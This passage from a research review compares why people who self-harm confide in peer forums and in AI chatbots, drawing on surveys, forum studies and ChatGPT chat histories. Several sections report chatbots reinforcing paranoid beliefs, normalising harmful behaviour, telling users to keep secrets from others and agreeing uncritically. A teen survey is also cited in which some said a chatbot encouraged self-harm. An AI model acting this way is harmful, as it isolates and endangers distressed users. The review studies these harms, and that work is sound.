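### Adults with recent mental health problems

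Varadarajan and colleagues studied an older group at much higher risk than Hopelab's participants, who were young but not necessarily in serious distress. They first read 230 Reddit posts about AI and distress to decide what to ask, then recruited 202 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. The participants' average age was 38. In the past year, 51.5% had experienced suicidal ideation, 20.8% had injured themselves without intending to die, and 10.4% had stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

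Nearly three quarters of participants (71.3%) were also in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3% had received no professional help in the past year. This partly explains why cost and waiting times ranked below not wanting to burden others and fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Smaller groups thought their problem was not serious enough for a professional (27.7%) or feared what might happen if they told one (21.3%). One participant in the last group said that if they went into hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

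Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that AI may be filling a gap in disclosure as well as a gap in access. They support this with a second question, which asked participants for their single most important reason. 49.0% picked an interpersonal reason and 18.8% picked an access barrier. But the list offered four interpersonal options and two about access, so the average was about 12% per interpersonal option and 9% per access option, a much smaller difference. Two of the four interpersonal options were also about having nobody trusted to talk to, or nobody available at that moment, which is different from having someone and wanting to spare them.

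The list also left out most of the attractions of a chatbot. Apart from a box for "another reason", it had no option for a chatbot's speed or the quality of its advice, both of which Hopelab's participants brought up unprompted. Nearly all the options were reasons to avoid people or go without them. Not wanting to be a burden was the most common choice, but it may not be the most common reason for using AI. Only 17.8% called it their most important reason, although no other option had a higher share.

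People who worry about being a burden may be wrong about how others would react. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good those others would feel about helping. Someone who always takes her troubles to a chatbot doesn't find this out. One 21-year-old in the survey, who had self-harmed and wanted to stop using AI for support, had "pushed people away with the excuse of not wanting to burden them".

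However, the experiments were not about crises, and Thorn's 18-year-old did suffer from looking after someone else. A teenager may be right to hesitate before telling another teenager. The argument is more convincing when she wants to avoid burdening a capable adult.

For most participants, AI was one of several sources of support, but 16.3% said it was their only one. Of this group, 70% had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year, compared with 48% of other participants, and 70% were not in care. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether AI had replaced other support or whether these participants had no other support to begin with.

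### Who reports harmful replies

Three quarters of participants (74.8%) found AI helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found it harmful or destabilising that often. People with past-year suicidal ideation reported similar benefits to those without, but more reliance, more attachment to a particular chatbot and more harmful experiences.

The survey asked about three kinds of reply that could make harm more likely. A chatbot had at some point in the past year reinforced an unrealistic or paranoid belief for 46.0% of participants, encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour for 28.2%, and discouraged 14.4% from talking to other people or suggested keeping a secret from them. Altogether, 54.0% had received at least one of the three. That share rose with the severity of people's problems:

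| Participants | Received at least one such reply |
|---|---|
| No active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 44.1% |
| Active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 66.7% |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year (21 people) | 90.5% |

The third group is very small and overlaps with the other two. The most common of the three replies concerned beliefs, and "harmful behaviour" could include drinking or skipping meals, so the figures don't mean that chatbots encouraged half of these adults to self-harm. Participants also described the replies from memory, in their own terms.

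People who used AI more often were no more likely to report such replies, so heavier use does not explain the pattern. A plausible explanation is that people in serious trouble raise more subjects on which agreement is dangerous. A chatbot that agrees with everything could do far more harm to someone who has decided that nobody would miss him than to someone complaining about a colleague. People who were very unwell may also have remembered or interpreted the replies more negatively.

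Of the 55 participants who had known a chatbot to encourage or normalise a harmful behaviour, about one in seven thought it should. The survey did not record their reasons, but Thorn's interviews suggest that some may feel defective and find it a relief to be treated as normal.

### Suggesting a professional or suggesting a friend

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, and 80.3% of those people agreed that they should. But participants who received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to say they had contacted a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), where 1 means no association, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

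By contrast, people whose chatbot more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). This suggestion was even more closely associated with contacting a professional than a suggestion to see a professional was. The questions about the two suggestions were in the same block of the survey and used the same scale, so a quirk of wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

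This may not mean that the chatbot's suggestion led people to contact someone. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned getting on with her, and a user who gets on with her sister is more likely to call her anyway. Many participants were also seeing a therapist already, which was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional. Trials of crisis referral can better separate the effect of the suggestion from differences between the people who receive it.

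Still, the result fits people's reasons for using AI. A helpline number doesn't help someone who is afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, and most people in therapy already know they can turn to one. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot could help a user choose someone safe, write a short message and ask whether that person has time to talk. Asking first would at least address the fear of being a burden. They did not test the idea, and it would not suit a teenager whose home is the source of the danger.

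### What people want a chatbot to do about suicidal thoughts

Participants ranked six possible responses to someone who tells a chatbot about thoughts of killing themselves. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last.

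Varadarajan and colleagues then calculated how strongly each participant preferred the three responses that show resources or bring in a human over the three that continue the conversation or ask questions first. The score ranges from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a human. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk.

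The highest-risk group, for whom clinicians would most want escalation, therefore wanted it least. But a score near zero means that they had no clear preference on average, not that they rejected crisis resources. The question was also hypothetical and about someone else, and what people would like in a crisis may differ from what would keep them safe.

Of the eight goals in the survey, staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges had the largest gap between how much it mattered to participants and how often AI helped. Help with this was very or extremely important to 107 participants, and 65 of them said AI provided it often or almost every time. Among the qualities they wanted in a chatbot, participants rated honesty about its uncertainty and limits highest and emotional warmth lowest, although they considered both important.

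### The two sets of reasons compared

| | Reason | Self-harm communities | AI confidants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Sparing family and friends | Yes, though members can burden one another | Yes, with no listener to burden |
| Shared | Avoiding judgement | Yes, usually behind a pseudonym | Yes, with no other person in the conversation |
| Shared | Care that is slow, unaffordable or has gone badly | Yes | Yes |
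| Shared | Sorting out thoughts by writing them down | Yes | Yes, with questions and summaries in reply |
| Shared | Learning ways to cope | From people who have tried them | Step by step, for the user's own situation |
| Shared | Help at night | If somebody is awake | Within seconds |
| Only peers | Meeting others who have self-harmed, including some who have stopped | Yes, among the most common reasons | No, though replies can sound like experience |
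| Only peers | Helping someone else | Yes | No |
| Only peers | Having other people see and acknowledge the distress | Yes | No |
| Only AI | An opinion on a quarrel from something with no friends to side with | Not among the reasons reported | Yes |
| Only AI | Telling nobody at all | No | Yes, apart from the company's access |

Some of the differences between the columns come from the questions. Coulson's categories didn't include burden and Varadarajan's list didn't include speed, so a reason missing from one study may still have mattered to its participants.

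Most of the reasons people give for confiding in both forums and chatbots are about avoiding the people around them or making up for missing care. Someone with only these reasons could use either, and a chatbot would require less of them. The reasons that only peers can satisfy depend on the other members being real people. If people act on the reasons they give, those who mainly want to unload their feelings should be more likely to leave forums for chatbots than those who want to belong or be useful. None of these studies followed people as they moved between the two.

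Forums also differ from chatbots in that people can read them without posting, though people rarely give this as a reason. In Harris and Roberts's survey, 78.8% of respondents read forum threads and 41.3% started them. A teenager can read a forum and learn that she is not the only one without having to disclose anything, but with a chatbot she has to type something first.

### Volunteers, and adults standing in for teenagers

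Everyone in these studies volunteered, and online disclosure is likely to matter to people who volunteer to discuss it. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* shows how much the choice of participants can affect results. Talking about suicide online was common among the young people interviewed in the community, but not among patients admitted to hospital after self-harm. In *Navigating Suicide-Related Online Content in Individuals With Lived Experience of Suicidality*, 59.7% of participants had discussed their own experiences offline, while only 22.1% had ever posted suicide-related content. Studies that recruit on forums may therefore make online disclosure look more typical than it is. The most private AI users may be the hardest to reach, since most young people in the survey by McBain and colleagues had told no one about asking a chatbot for mental health advice.

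People may also not know their own reasons, or may give the reasons that sound best. "I didn't want to worry my mother" is easier to say than "I wanted something that would agree with me".

The most important limit of these studies is their participants' ages. Thorn and colleagues set a minimum age of 18, partly to avoid needing a third party's consent, so their participants were looking back on adolescence. Coulson's sample included 13-year-olds but also people in their sixties. Everyone in Varadarajan's survey was an adult. Hopelab spoke to younger teenagers, but not about self-harm in particular.

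Teenagers probably confide for broadly the same reasons as adults. The British survey of people aged 16 to over 65 found much the same motives for posting at every age, although adolescents more often wrote to vent. Adults are a worse guide to teenagers' access to care. Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, point out that most adolescents who self-injure receive no formal treatment, whereas most of Varadarajan's participants did. Cost, waiting times and the fear that a professional will tell their parents may well matter more to 15-year-olds than to these adults.

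Harmful replies could also be a bigger problem for younger people. The younger adults in Varadarajan's survey reported more harmful replies, more reliance on AI and more shame about using it, even though they did not use it more often. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a survey of 3,466 American teenagers in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm, with higher rates at younger ages. That is more than the 12% of teenagers who told Pew they had ever gone to a chatbot for emotional support. Some of these replies may have come up in role play or other conversations unrelated to support, and some respondents may have counted any reply that failed to object to self-harm.

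## What the posts in self-harm communities show

Four studies provide most of the evidence on what people who self-harm post online, and they found their material in different ways.

Whitlock, Powers and Eckenrode (2006), in *The Virtual Cutting Edge*, used five search engines to find 406 message boards about self-injury. They then coded 3,219 posts written over two months on some of the busiest boards. The article gives both ten and six as the number of boards coded. About 80% of members said they were 14 to 20 years old.

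*Building an online community to encourage communication and collaborative learning* (Owens, Sharkey and colleagues, 2012) describes SharpTalk, a British forum that researchers built to see whether young people who self-harm and health professionals could talk to each other online. The researchers recruited 77 people aged 16 to 25, most of whom had self-harmed in the past month, and 18 professionals and students. The professionals hardly posted. The reasons they gave included feeling overwhelmed by the young people's distress and worrying about saying the wrong thing. SharpTalk, which ran for 14 weeks, therefore became a peer community with moderators.

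For *#Online harms or benefits?*, Lavis and Winter (2020) collected public posts and comments from Twitter, Reddit and Instagram in 2018 and 2019 and interviewed ten young people. They used online ethnography, which means observing interactions closely to understand what they mean to the people involved.

In *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media*, Bye, Trevillion and colleagues (2026) followed 362 patients of a London mental health service, aged 13 to 25, for six months and asked them for their social media data. Twenty had shared images within a week of self-harming.

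| Study | Material | How researchers found it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitlock and colleagues | 3,219 posts | Searched for self-injury boards | Informal support was the most common exchange (28.3% of posts) |
| Owens and colleagues | About 6,000 posts | Built a forum and recruited members from existing ones | Members supported one another in crises and urged one another to get help |
| Lavis and Winter | 10,169 posts and 36,934 comments | Searched for self-harm hashtags and conversations | Peer support was central to the interactions |
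| Bye and colleagues | 99 images | Followed patients and obtained their data | No image showed self-harm |

### What members write about

In Whitlock's study, informal support included welcoming newcomers and telling someone to breathe slowly. The next most common subject was what had triggered self-harm (19.5% of posts). Conflict with someone important to the member was the most common trigger, in about a third of these posts. Members also wrote about keeping self-harm secret (9.1%), how addictive it felt (8.9%) and professional help (7.1%). In 6.2% of posts, they asked for or shared techniques.

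There were between four and five supportive posts for every post about techniques. But one post about a technique could do more harm than several kind replies can undo. Whitlock and colleagues did not record what sort of support each post offered, so a reply that comforted someone by playing down an injury would count as support. On the other hand, they preferred boards with little moderation, where they expected less censorship, and techniques were probably a more common subject there than on strictly moderated sites.

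The images Bye and colleagues studied suggest that people who post about self-harm also post about other things, which a search for self-harm posts would miss. More than half of the images (54 of 99) had a positive mood, and they included pictures of friends, pets, outings and music-making. Four mentioned self-harm or suicidality in words. Bye and colleagues describe these as largely "normalising" self-harm and encouraging people to seek help. By "normalising", they seem to mean making self-harm easier to talk about rather than making it seem an expected response to distress.

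Bye and colleagues also suggest that young people may withdraw from social media on the day they self-harm, since only six images dated from that day. However, they compared that day with two seven-day periods, in which participants posted 46 and 47 images. That is between six and seven a day, so six is about what one would expect if nothing had changed.

The sample is also very small, with only 20 of the 122 patients who self-harmed during the six months contributing images to the analysis. Participants chose what to hand over. The researchers had no images from Snapchat or TikTok and did not process private messages. Platforms may have removed some graphic images before anyone could study them.

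### How an exchange can make self-harm seem ordinary

When a 16-year-old writes on a forum that she argued with her father and hurt herself again, the replies can make self-harm seem more normal to her, even if nobody encourages it.

When a teenager posts that she hurt herself after a row, other members may treat it as routine. They tell her that they are sorry to hear it, that they did the same last week, and that she shouldn't feel bad. She was expecting disgust, so this is a great relief. But nobody asks what else might have helped after the row, and the conversation moves on to her father. *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* (Dyson, Hartling and colleagues, 2016) describes an analysis of 65 message board posts by Karen Rodham and others, in which replies to accounts of harmful behaviour tended to minimise its severity. Across the reviewed studies, support tended to deal with feelings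 more than with solving problems.

Someone may then give her safety advice, such as how to look after an injury or limit the damage next time. The advice may be sensible, but it assumes she will hurt herself again. Dyson and colleagues report that SharpTalk members talked about self-harm as a routine activity while also suggesting ways to stay safe. Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues (2011), in *Problem presentation and responses on an online forum for young people*, found that members often gave advice nobody had asked for, and that it was mostly mundane and cautious. Such advice may influence members strongly. In *Online discussion forums for young people who self-harm*, SharpTalk members reported learning more about mental health from forums than from information sites.

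If she keeps reading, she may start to compare herself with other members. One SharpTalk participant said of larger sites that "it does get very competitive", and had often felt that acceptance depended on feeling worse or self-harming more severely than everyone else. Dyson and colleagues describe groups that accepted people whose self-harm seemed to come from "real" problems and were suspicious of anyone who seemed to want attention. A row with her father may not seem serious enough. That suspicion might explain why members often acknowledged advice and then rejected it, since a problem that is easy to solve could make a person look inauthentic.

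Over time, self-harm can become part of a teenager's identity in the group. On the boards in Whitlock's study, nearly all members had a profile picture, which often referred to self-harm, and some used song lyrics about it as a signature. In *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, Sukhija, Mancinelli and colleagues (2025) analysed 410 posts containing slang for self-harm from two Reddit communities. The slang appeared most often in connection with belonging, medical care, and sarcasm or self-deprecation. A private vocabulary helps members recognise one another, but the study can't show how common the slang is because it included only posts that contained it.

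Some services try to prevent this kind of identity from forming. ReachOut, an Australian youth mental health service, asks forum members to write "person who self-harms" and to avoid labels that define someone by the behaviour.

Stopping can become harder once self-harm is what she has in common with her friends. Whitlock and colleagues suggest that the prospect of losing support they need may make people less keen to find other ways to cope. This is plausible, but they inferred it from posts and did not observe anyone being held back in this way. The studies also do not count how many members go through all these stages.

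### How an exchange can interrupt self-harm

Many posts in the same communities encourage members to resist self-harm. National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, reports that Lavis and Winter found widespread support of this kind, with members celebrating small achievements as well as large ones. In Whitlock's sample, 120 posts announced how long the writer had gone without self-harming. The researchers classed these under addiction, but such posts also give other members something to praise.

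Members can also help someone get through a particular evening or week. A SharpTalk participant who was working through painful memories in counselling wrote that they felt like self-harming, but that it was not a good idea with graduation on Friday. Another member, graduating the same day, suggested that they both hold off until then. A third invited the first to talk to the group instead. Owens and colleagues call holding off together a "no-harm" pact. It commits them to much less than a promise to stop for good, and gives them company while the urge passes. Some of the ten forum users interviewed in a study reviewed by Dyson and colleagues reported that writing could also take the place of self-harm for a while.

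A pact can also create a sense of duty. Members of SharpTalk felt that they would let others down if they self-harmed after receiving encouragement. This could help someone resist, but it may also make a relapse harder to admit.

SharpTalk members frequently told one another to get professional help. One participant felt ill after an injury but was scared to see a doctor because of a recent bad experience. The surgery had no appointments and had suggested going to hospital if worried, but the participant had not mentioned self-harm and was afraid of wasting the hospital's time. Another member suggested ringing the surgery back and saying it was an emergency. This advice was useful because it addressed the participant's obstacles, treating the injury as worth a doctor's time and offering an alternative to the hospital.

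In a second study, Whitlock and colleagues looked for such patterns in 50 posts from each of 60 frequent posters. Those who offered more informal support were also more likely to suggest professional treatment (a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). People who shared techniques were somewhat more likely to discourage others from telling anyone about their self-harm (0.33). The first correlation is fairly strong, but the second is less secure because the researchers calculated 136 correlations, and about seven would look significant by chance.

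Stories of recovery might also turn people away from self-harm, but they seem to be uncommon in some places. In an analysis of comments on YouTube videos about self-injury, fewer than 3% encouraged or mentioned recovery, whereas about 22% admired the quality of the video. The analysis is summarised in *Correction* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2018), a corrected set of tables for their review of research on internet use and self-harm. Commenters are responding partly to a performance, and the person who made the video may never reply. On SharpTalk, a 25-year-old introduced themselves by writing that they had not self-harmed for about four months and knew how quickly that could change. A newcomer may find this more believable than a story with a tidy ending.

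This support depends on someone replying. An early crisis post on SharpTalk received a supportive reply within ten minutes. But the researchers had divided participants into three groups, and the one with the fewest young people averaged only 11 posts a day, compared with 43 and 79 in the others. Some crisis posts went unanswered, and one member wrote of feeling lonely there because hardly anyone was posting. The researchers became so worried that they reorganised the forum after three weeks.

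Researchers have also looked for the kinds of replies that come before an improvement. They matched users of Reddit mental health forums who had similar histories, and compared those who received a particular word or phrase in replies with those who did not. They then checked who later posted in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Replies that built people's confidence or sense of belonging seemed most protective, but most of the protective associations for individual phrases were too weak to rule out chance.

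Some supportive phrases, including "stay strong", were followed by more posting in the suicide forum. People probably say "stay strong" to those who are visibly struggling, and matching on past posts may not remove the difference between them and others, so the phrase itself may not have done harm. Posting there is also a way of asking for help, so it is not a clear sign that someone is getting worse.

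### When one reply does both

Normalisation and interruption often occur in the same message. The SharpTalk member who suggested ringing the surgery steered someone towards medical care but did not mention the self-harm itself. A reader could conclude that only the injury needs attention. But a lecture might have stopped the participant from asking again.

Counting days without self-harm can have mixed effects. It gives a 16-year-old a reason to hold out tonight and lets others congratulate her. But if she relapses after 40 days, the count returns to zero, and she may feel she has lost all her progress. The usual word for not self-harming, "clean", implies that someone who has relapsed is dirty. ReachOut asks its members not to use it.

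On the boards Whitlock studied, an entirely supportive message might appear beside a profile picture that referred to self-harm. The writer could urge someone to see a therapist while the picture showed that self-harm was still part of the writer's own identity.

The effect of a reply also depends on who reads it. Advice on caring for an injury may protect someone who has already self-harmed or is certain to do so, but it may suggest to someone who is still undecided that people on the forum expect her to go ahead. A nurse giving this advice in private can judge which of the two she is talking to, while a forum member posting in an open thread gives it to both.

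Sorting posts into helpful and harmful ones can be misleading. Whitlock and colleagues allowed a post to have several codes, although most received only one. In their second study, members who discouraged others from telling anyone were more likely than other members to ask for advice on stopping, and those who shared techniques offered about as much support as anyone else. The person giving dangerous advice may be a teenager who is trying to stop and wants to help.

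### What human moderators do

Moderation varied across the boards Whitlock and colleagues studied. Strict moderators blocked posts that might make someone want to self-harm, less strict ones labelled them, and the most relaxed left everything alone. ReachOut's rules require members who write about distress to include the steps they are taking to cope. If they don't know what to do, they can ask the forum for ideas. The rules also warn that moderators are not there around the clock and can't give immediate support.

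SharpTalk supervised its 77 young participants more closely than most volunteer-run communities could. Clinicians were on call, and its six moderators, who had a day's training, covered the site from 6 pm to 2 am and for an hour in the morning. The moderators read private messages as well as public posts, and participants knew this.

The researchers expected the moderators to stay in the background and enforce the rules. When the health professionals did not appear, the moderators began answering crisis posts and chatting with members. In one exchange, a participant wrote that they ruined everything. A moderator asked what had happened that day, recalled how well the participant had been doing with their new flat, and offered to talk. The moderators were not trained therapists and learned some of their approach by watching the young people support one another.

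Participants valued this. One explained that moderators could offer support that members still going through the same thing might not be able to give. This could matter a great deal to the 16-year-old on the forum, because if everyone who replies to her is also struggling, they may have little energy to offer more than sympathy.

Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues (2011), in *Membership and boundary maintenance on an online self-harm forum*, found that young members challenged apparent rule-breaking more often than moderators did, and also gave most of the health advice. Advice may be easier to accept from a peer, but its safety then depends on what members know.

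Moderators may write very little, even on a professionally run service. National Elf Service's *Youth online discussion forums* describes an analysis of 3,657 forum posts from Kooth, a British online counselling service for people aged 11 to 25. Moderators wrote about 3% of them. But the number of posts moderators write is a poor measure of their influence on a forum, because the posts they block never appear.

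It is hard to tell how much difference moderation makes. *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025) cites earlier research indicating that moderated peer support could improve well-being. But people may have benefited from the company rather than the moderation. To show that moderation helped, researchers would need to compare a moderated community with a similar one that had less moderation, and SharpTalk had no unmoderated group.

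The available comparisons are suggestive at best. In four Facebook groups covered by Dyson's review, 21.6% of posts mocked people or encouraged self-harm. That is very different from SharpTalk, but the groups also differed in size, openness and members. The only strictly moderated board that Whitlock studied had the smallest share of members who had never posted (14%, compared with 30% to 65% elsewhere). People may post more readily where they feel safe, but one board is not enough to show this.

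The label "moderated" is also used loosely. *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* counts research on Twitter, Reddit and Instagram as studies of moderated online support. Those platforms have rules and remove some posts, but a teenager there has no moderator who knows how her week has gone, as SharpTalk's moderators did. The review found that users valued information on hiding self-harm as well as on seeking treatment, so a moderated site can still contain material that makes self-harm easier to continue.

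SharpTalk's researchers knew of no serious harm to any of the 77 participants during the 14-week study and never had to use their emergency procedures. This is encouraging, but serious incidents are rare enough that a group this small might well have had none in that time on a much less carefully run site.

### Lavis and Winter's case against contagion

Lavis and Winter argue that young people who look at self-harm content online are likely to be self-harming already. Public concern about these communities often assumes contagion, in which a young person sees self-harm online and then does it. According to Lavis and Winter, these young people go online to understand what they are doing and to find help, because people around them react badly and services are hard to reach. They mostly find other young people trying to look after them.

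On this view, even a graphic image may mean something different to other members than to an outsider. Lavis and Winter interpret some of these images as cries for help from people who could not put their distress into words. Other users responded with support. If a platform removes the image, it may also remove the chance for anyone to reply. In *Online self-harm content might provide peer support to young people*, an article from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health (ACAMH), Lavis says that "moves to eradicate self-harm content risk being harmful". In *Self-harm and social media*, an article for a general audience, Lavis and Winter urge politicians and health professionals to ask what in society leads young people to self-harm.

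The study describes helpers who felt overwhelmed, worried that they were not doing enough, or felt the urge to self-harm again, and it does not claim that the content is harmless. These harms come from caring for others, so a model based only on imitation would not account for them.

In a separate survey by Harris and Roberts, nine in ten forum users had begun to self-harm before they first visited a self-harm site. This is a strong argument against the idea that these communities lead large numbers of happy teenagers to self-harm.

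A community can still lead someone who already self-harms to do so more often, learn a more dangerous method or give up looking for alternatives. Whitlock and colleagues worried about this group, as well as about people who were only exploring. If social learning works through norms, as theories of conformity suggest, it could keep self-harm going without causing anyone's first episode. Friendly replies do not rule this out, because a group's warmth is part of why newcomers want to be like its members.

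Lavis and Winter's evidence is best for showing what happens between people who post. They found their material through self-harm hashtags and conversations, and often had to judge a poster's age from clues such as slang or mentions of school. Ten interviews add some depth, but they can't show how many readers were already self-harming.

Most of the uncertainty concerns people who read without posting. On four of the ten boards in Whitlock's study, more than half of registered members had never written anything, and visitors could often read without registering. A 13-year-old who reads for an hour every night may learn that she is not alone, or she may learn a technique for self-harm, but an analysis of posts would show neither. Silent readers may also differ from those who write, for instance by being younger or more ashamed, so researchers cannot assume the exchanges affect both groups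 in the same way.

Posts also show little about what their writers do later. A member who agrees to wait until Friday may self-harm on Thursday and never mention it. Someone who stops posting may have recovered, moved to another site or become much worse. Even on SharpTalk, where the researchers had everyone's email address and recorded every visit, 30 of the 77 young people had stopped logging in by the end of the fifth week.

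## What chat histories and users' own accounts show about reliance on AI

Reliance develops over weeks or months, so a single conversation is poor evidence of it. Better sources are chat histories that users donate, users' posts about their own habits, and companies' counts of their own traffic. These all come from real use, whereas audits with test accounts, such as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, show only how a product responds to testers posing as teenagers.

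### A pattern that no single reply reveals

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, whose average age was 36. All of them completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the previous two weeks, and 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

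These 195 people used ChatGPT about as much as the others, with a median of 101 conversations compared with 106. The two groups differed in what they talked about and when.

| Measure | Fewer symptoms (PHQ-8 below 10) | More symptoms (10 or above) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations involving loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
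| Conversations seeking emotional support (annotated subset) | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT recommended a professional (health and mental health conversations) | 16.0% | 16.9% |

The annotated subset contained all 23,257 conversations about health or mental health and an equal number about other subjects. Because this heavily over-represents health, the 11.3% is not a share of everything these people discussed. They sought support in only 1.6% and 0.6% of the conversations about other subjects.

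If two people each had 100 conversations with ChatGPT in a year and matched the averages for their groups, the one with more symptoms would have about 14 late at night and 6 about mental health, compared with about 10 and 3 for the other. The few extra conversations would be scattered among requests for help with emails and travel plans. Someone who read one of them might find a tired woman asking whether she had been unfair to her sister, followed by a reasonable answer. They would have to read the whole year's conversations to notice that she asks about her sister every few weeks, always after midnight.

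On a forum, somebody who remembers a user's earlier posts might notice a change, just as the SharpTalk moderator remembered a participant's new flat from earlier evenings. In a private chat, only the user and the company's systems have access to the history. Sehgal and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots could take earlier conversations into account, for example by pointing to outside help when someone discloses much more than usual. They expect people to dismiss a prompt that appears every time health comes up.

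The nearly equal rates of professional recommendations are weaker evidence of a failure to respond to greater need than they seem. About 71% of the conversations behind this measure were about health topics other than mental health, so many of the recommendations may have been to see a doctor about something physical. After the researchers adjusted for topic, type of model and other differences, the rate was 2.6 percentage points higher in the group with more symptoms, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to five points. More recommendations might also have made little difference. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, adults whose chatbot suggested professional help more often were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional.

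ChatGPT also did not seem to flatter people with more symptoms more than it flattered others. Its replies to them scored slightly higher for uncritical agreement (1.58 against 1.42 on a five-point scale), but this difference was no longer reliable after similar adjustments. People with more symptoms did more often bring up subjects on which agreement could do harm.

The best model that Sehgal and colleagues trained on language alone was not much better than chance at picking out depressed users. Only about a third of the people it flagged had a score of 10 or more, and it missed half of those who did.

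The groups overlapped a great deal, and many people with few symptoms also chatted at 2 am. Insomnia or shift work could explain some of the night-time use. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the labels for topics and support seeking, and the researchers did not validate them. The questionnaire covered two weeks, while most chat histories covered many months. However, the gap in mental health conversations was at least as large in the 90 days before the survey (6.5% against 3.2%).

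The histories show that people with depressive symptoms seek support from ChatGPT more often, which may or may not be reliance. They cannot show whether users turned to ChatGPT instead of other people or as well as them, or whether anyone would have struggled without it. A 15-year-old's history could also look quite different from a 36-year-old's.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to reliance than time spent is.

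Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies these percentages to more than 800 million users, so each 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

Counting something this rare is difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and that a detector catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Just over half of the people it flags would not be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The 0.15% also leaves out people who only hint at suicide. Different people may be in crisis each week, so the share over a year could be much higher.

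OpenAI did not break these estimates down by age or give a separate figure for self-harm without suicidal intent. A year later it published its first report on teenagers. They used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a single week.

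These figures make it unlikely that most teenagers rely on ChatGPT for emotional support, but a small group still could. A girl who gets help with chemistry at five o'clock and writes at midnight that she can't cope would be counted among the nine in ten, and a quarter of an hour is long enough for the midnight conversation.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. Some of these teenagers would have stopped by then anyway, and the Geo News report mentions no comparison with conversations without a reminder.

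### From comfort to difficulty stopping

Teenagers' own accounts come mainly from Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who said or implied they were 13 to 17. The larger study by Namvarpour and colleagues, which proposed the three components of reciprocity, used 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. Those posts discussed ChatGPT, Replika and Janitor AI as well as Character.AI. Both articles paraphrase the posts so that nobody can trace them by searching for the wording.

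In the Character.AI posts, the most common reasons for starting to use the chatbots were emotional. Coping with distress, loneliness and mental health support came up 76 times, and creativity or entertainment 18 times. But more than two thirds of the posts gave neither kind of reason.

Some of the early uses seem helpful. In the larger study, one user found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person. A third practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. That practice led to a conversation with a real person, as a good friend's encouragement might have.

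Others became attached to the character itself, as seen in 43 of the 318 Character.AI posts. One teenager had seen a character as a girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. Another felt steadier talking to parental figures on the app because their own parents often seemed to dislike them.

Some users then began to find people less satisfying than the chatbot. One wrote that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for people to meet their expectations. Another had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to Character.AI, and regretted it. Some gave up drawing, skipped classes or lost sleep. These accounts describe reliance in the full sense, because the chatbot had displaced other support and other parts of life.

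Many of those who tried to stop found it hard. In 15 posts, teenagers described quitting and coming back, and one had deleted the app many times but reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Embarrassment was also an obstacle. Some had told a chatbot things they couldn't tell anyone else, and they hid how much they used it because they expected people to judge them.

Neither study includes a teenager whose story covers this whole path. In the Character.AI study, 268 of the 291 users contributed only one post, so Namvarpour and colleagues assembled the sequence largely from different people at different points. Some teenagers may stay at the first stage for years, and others may have withdrawn from their friends before they opened the app.

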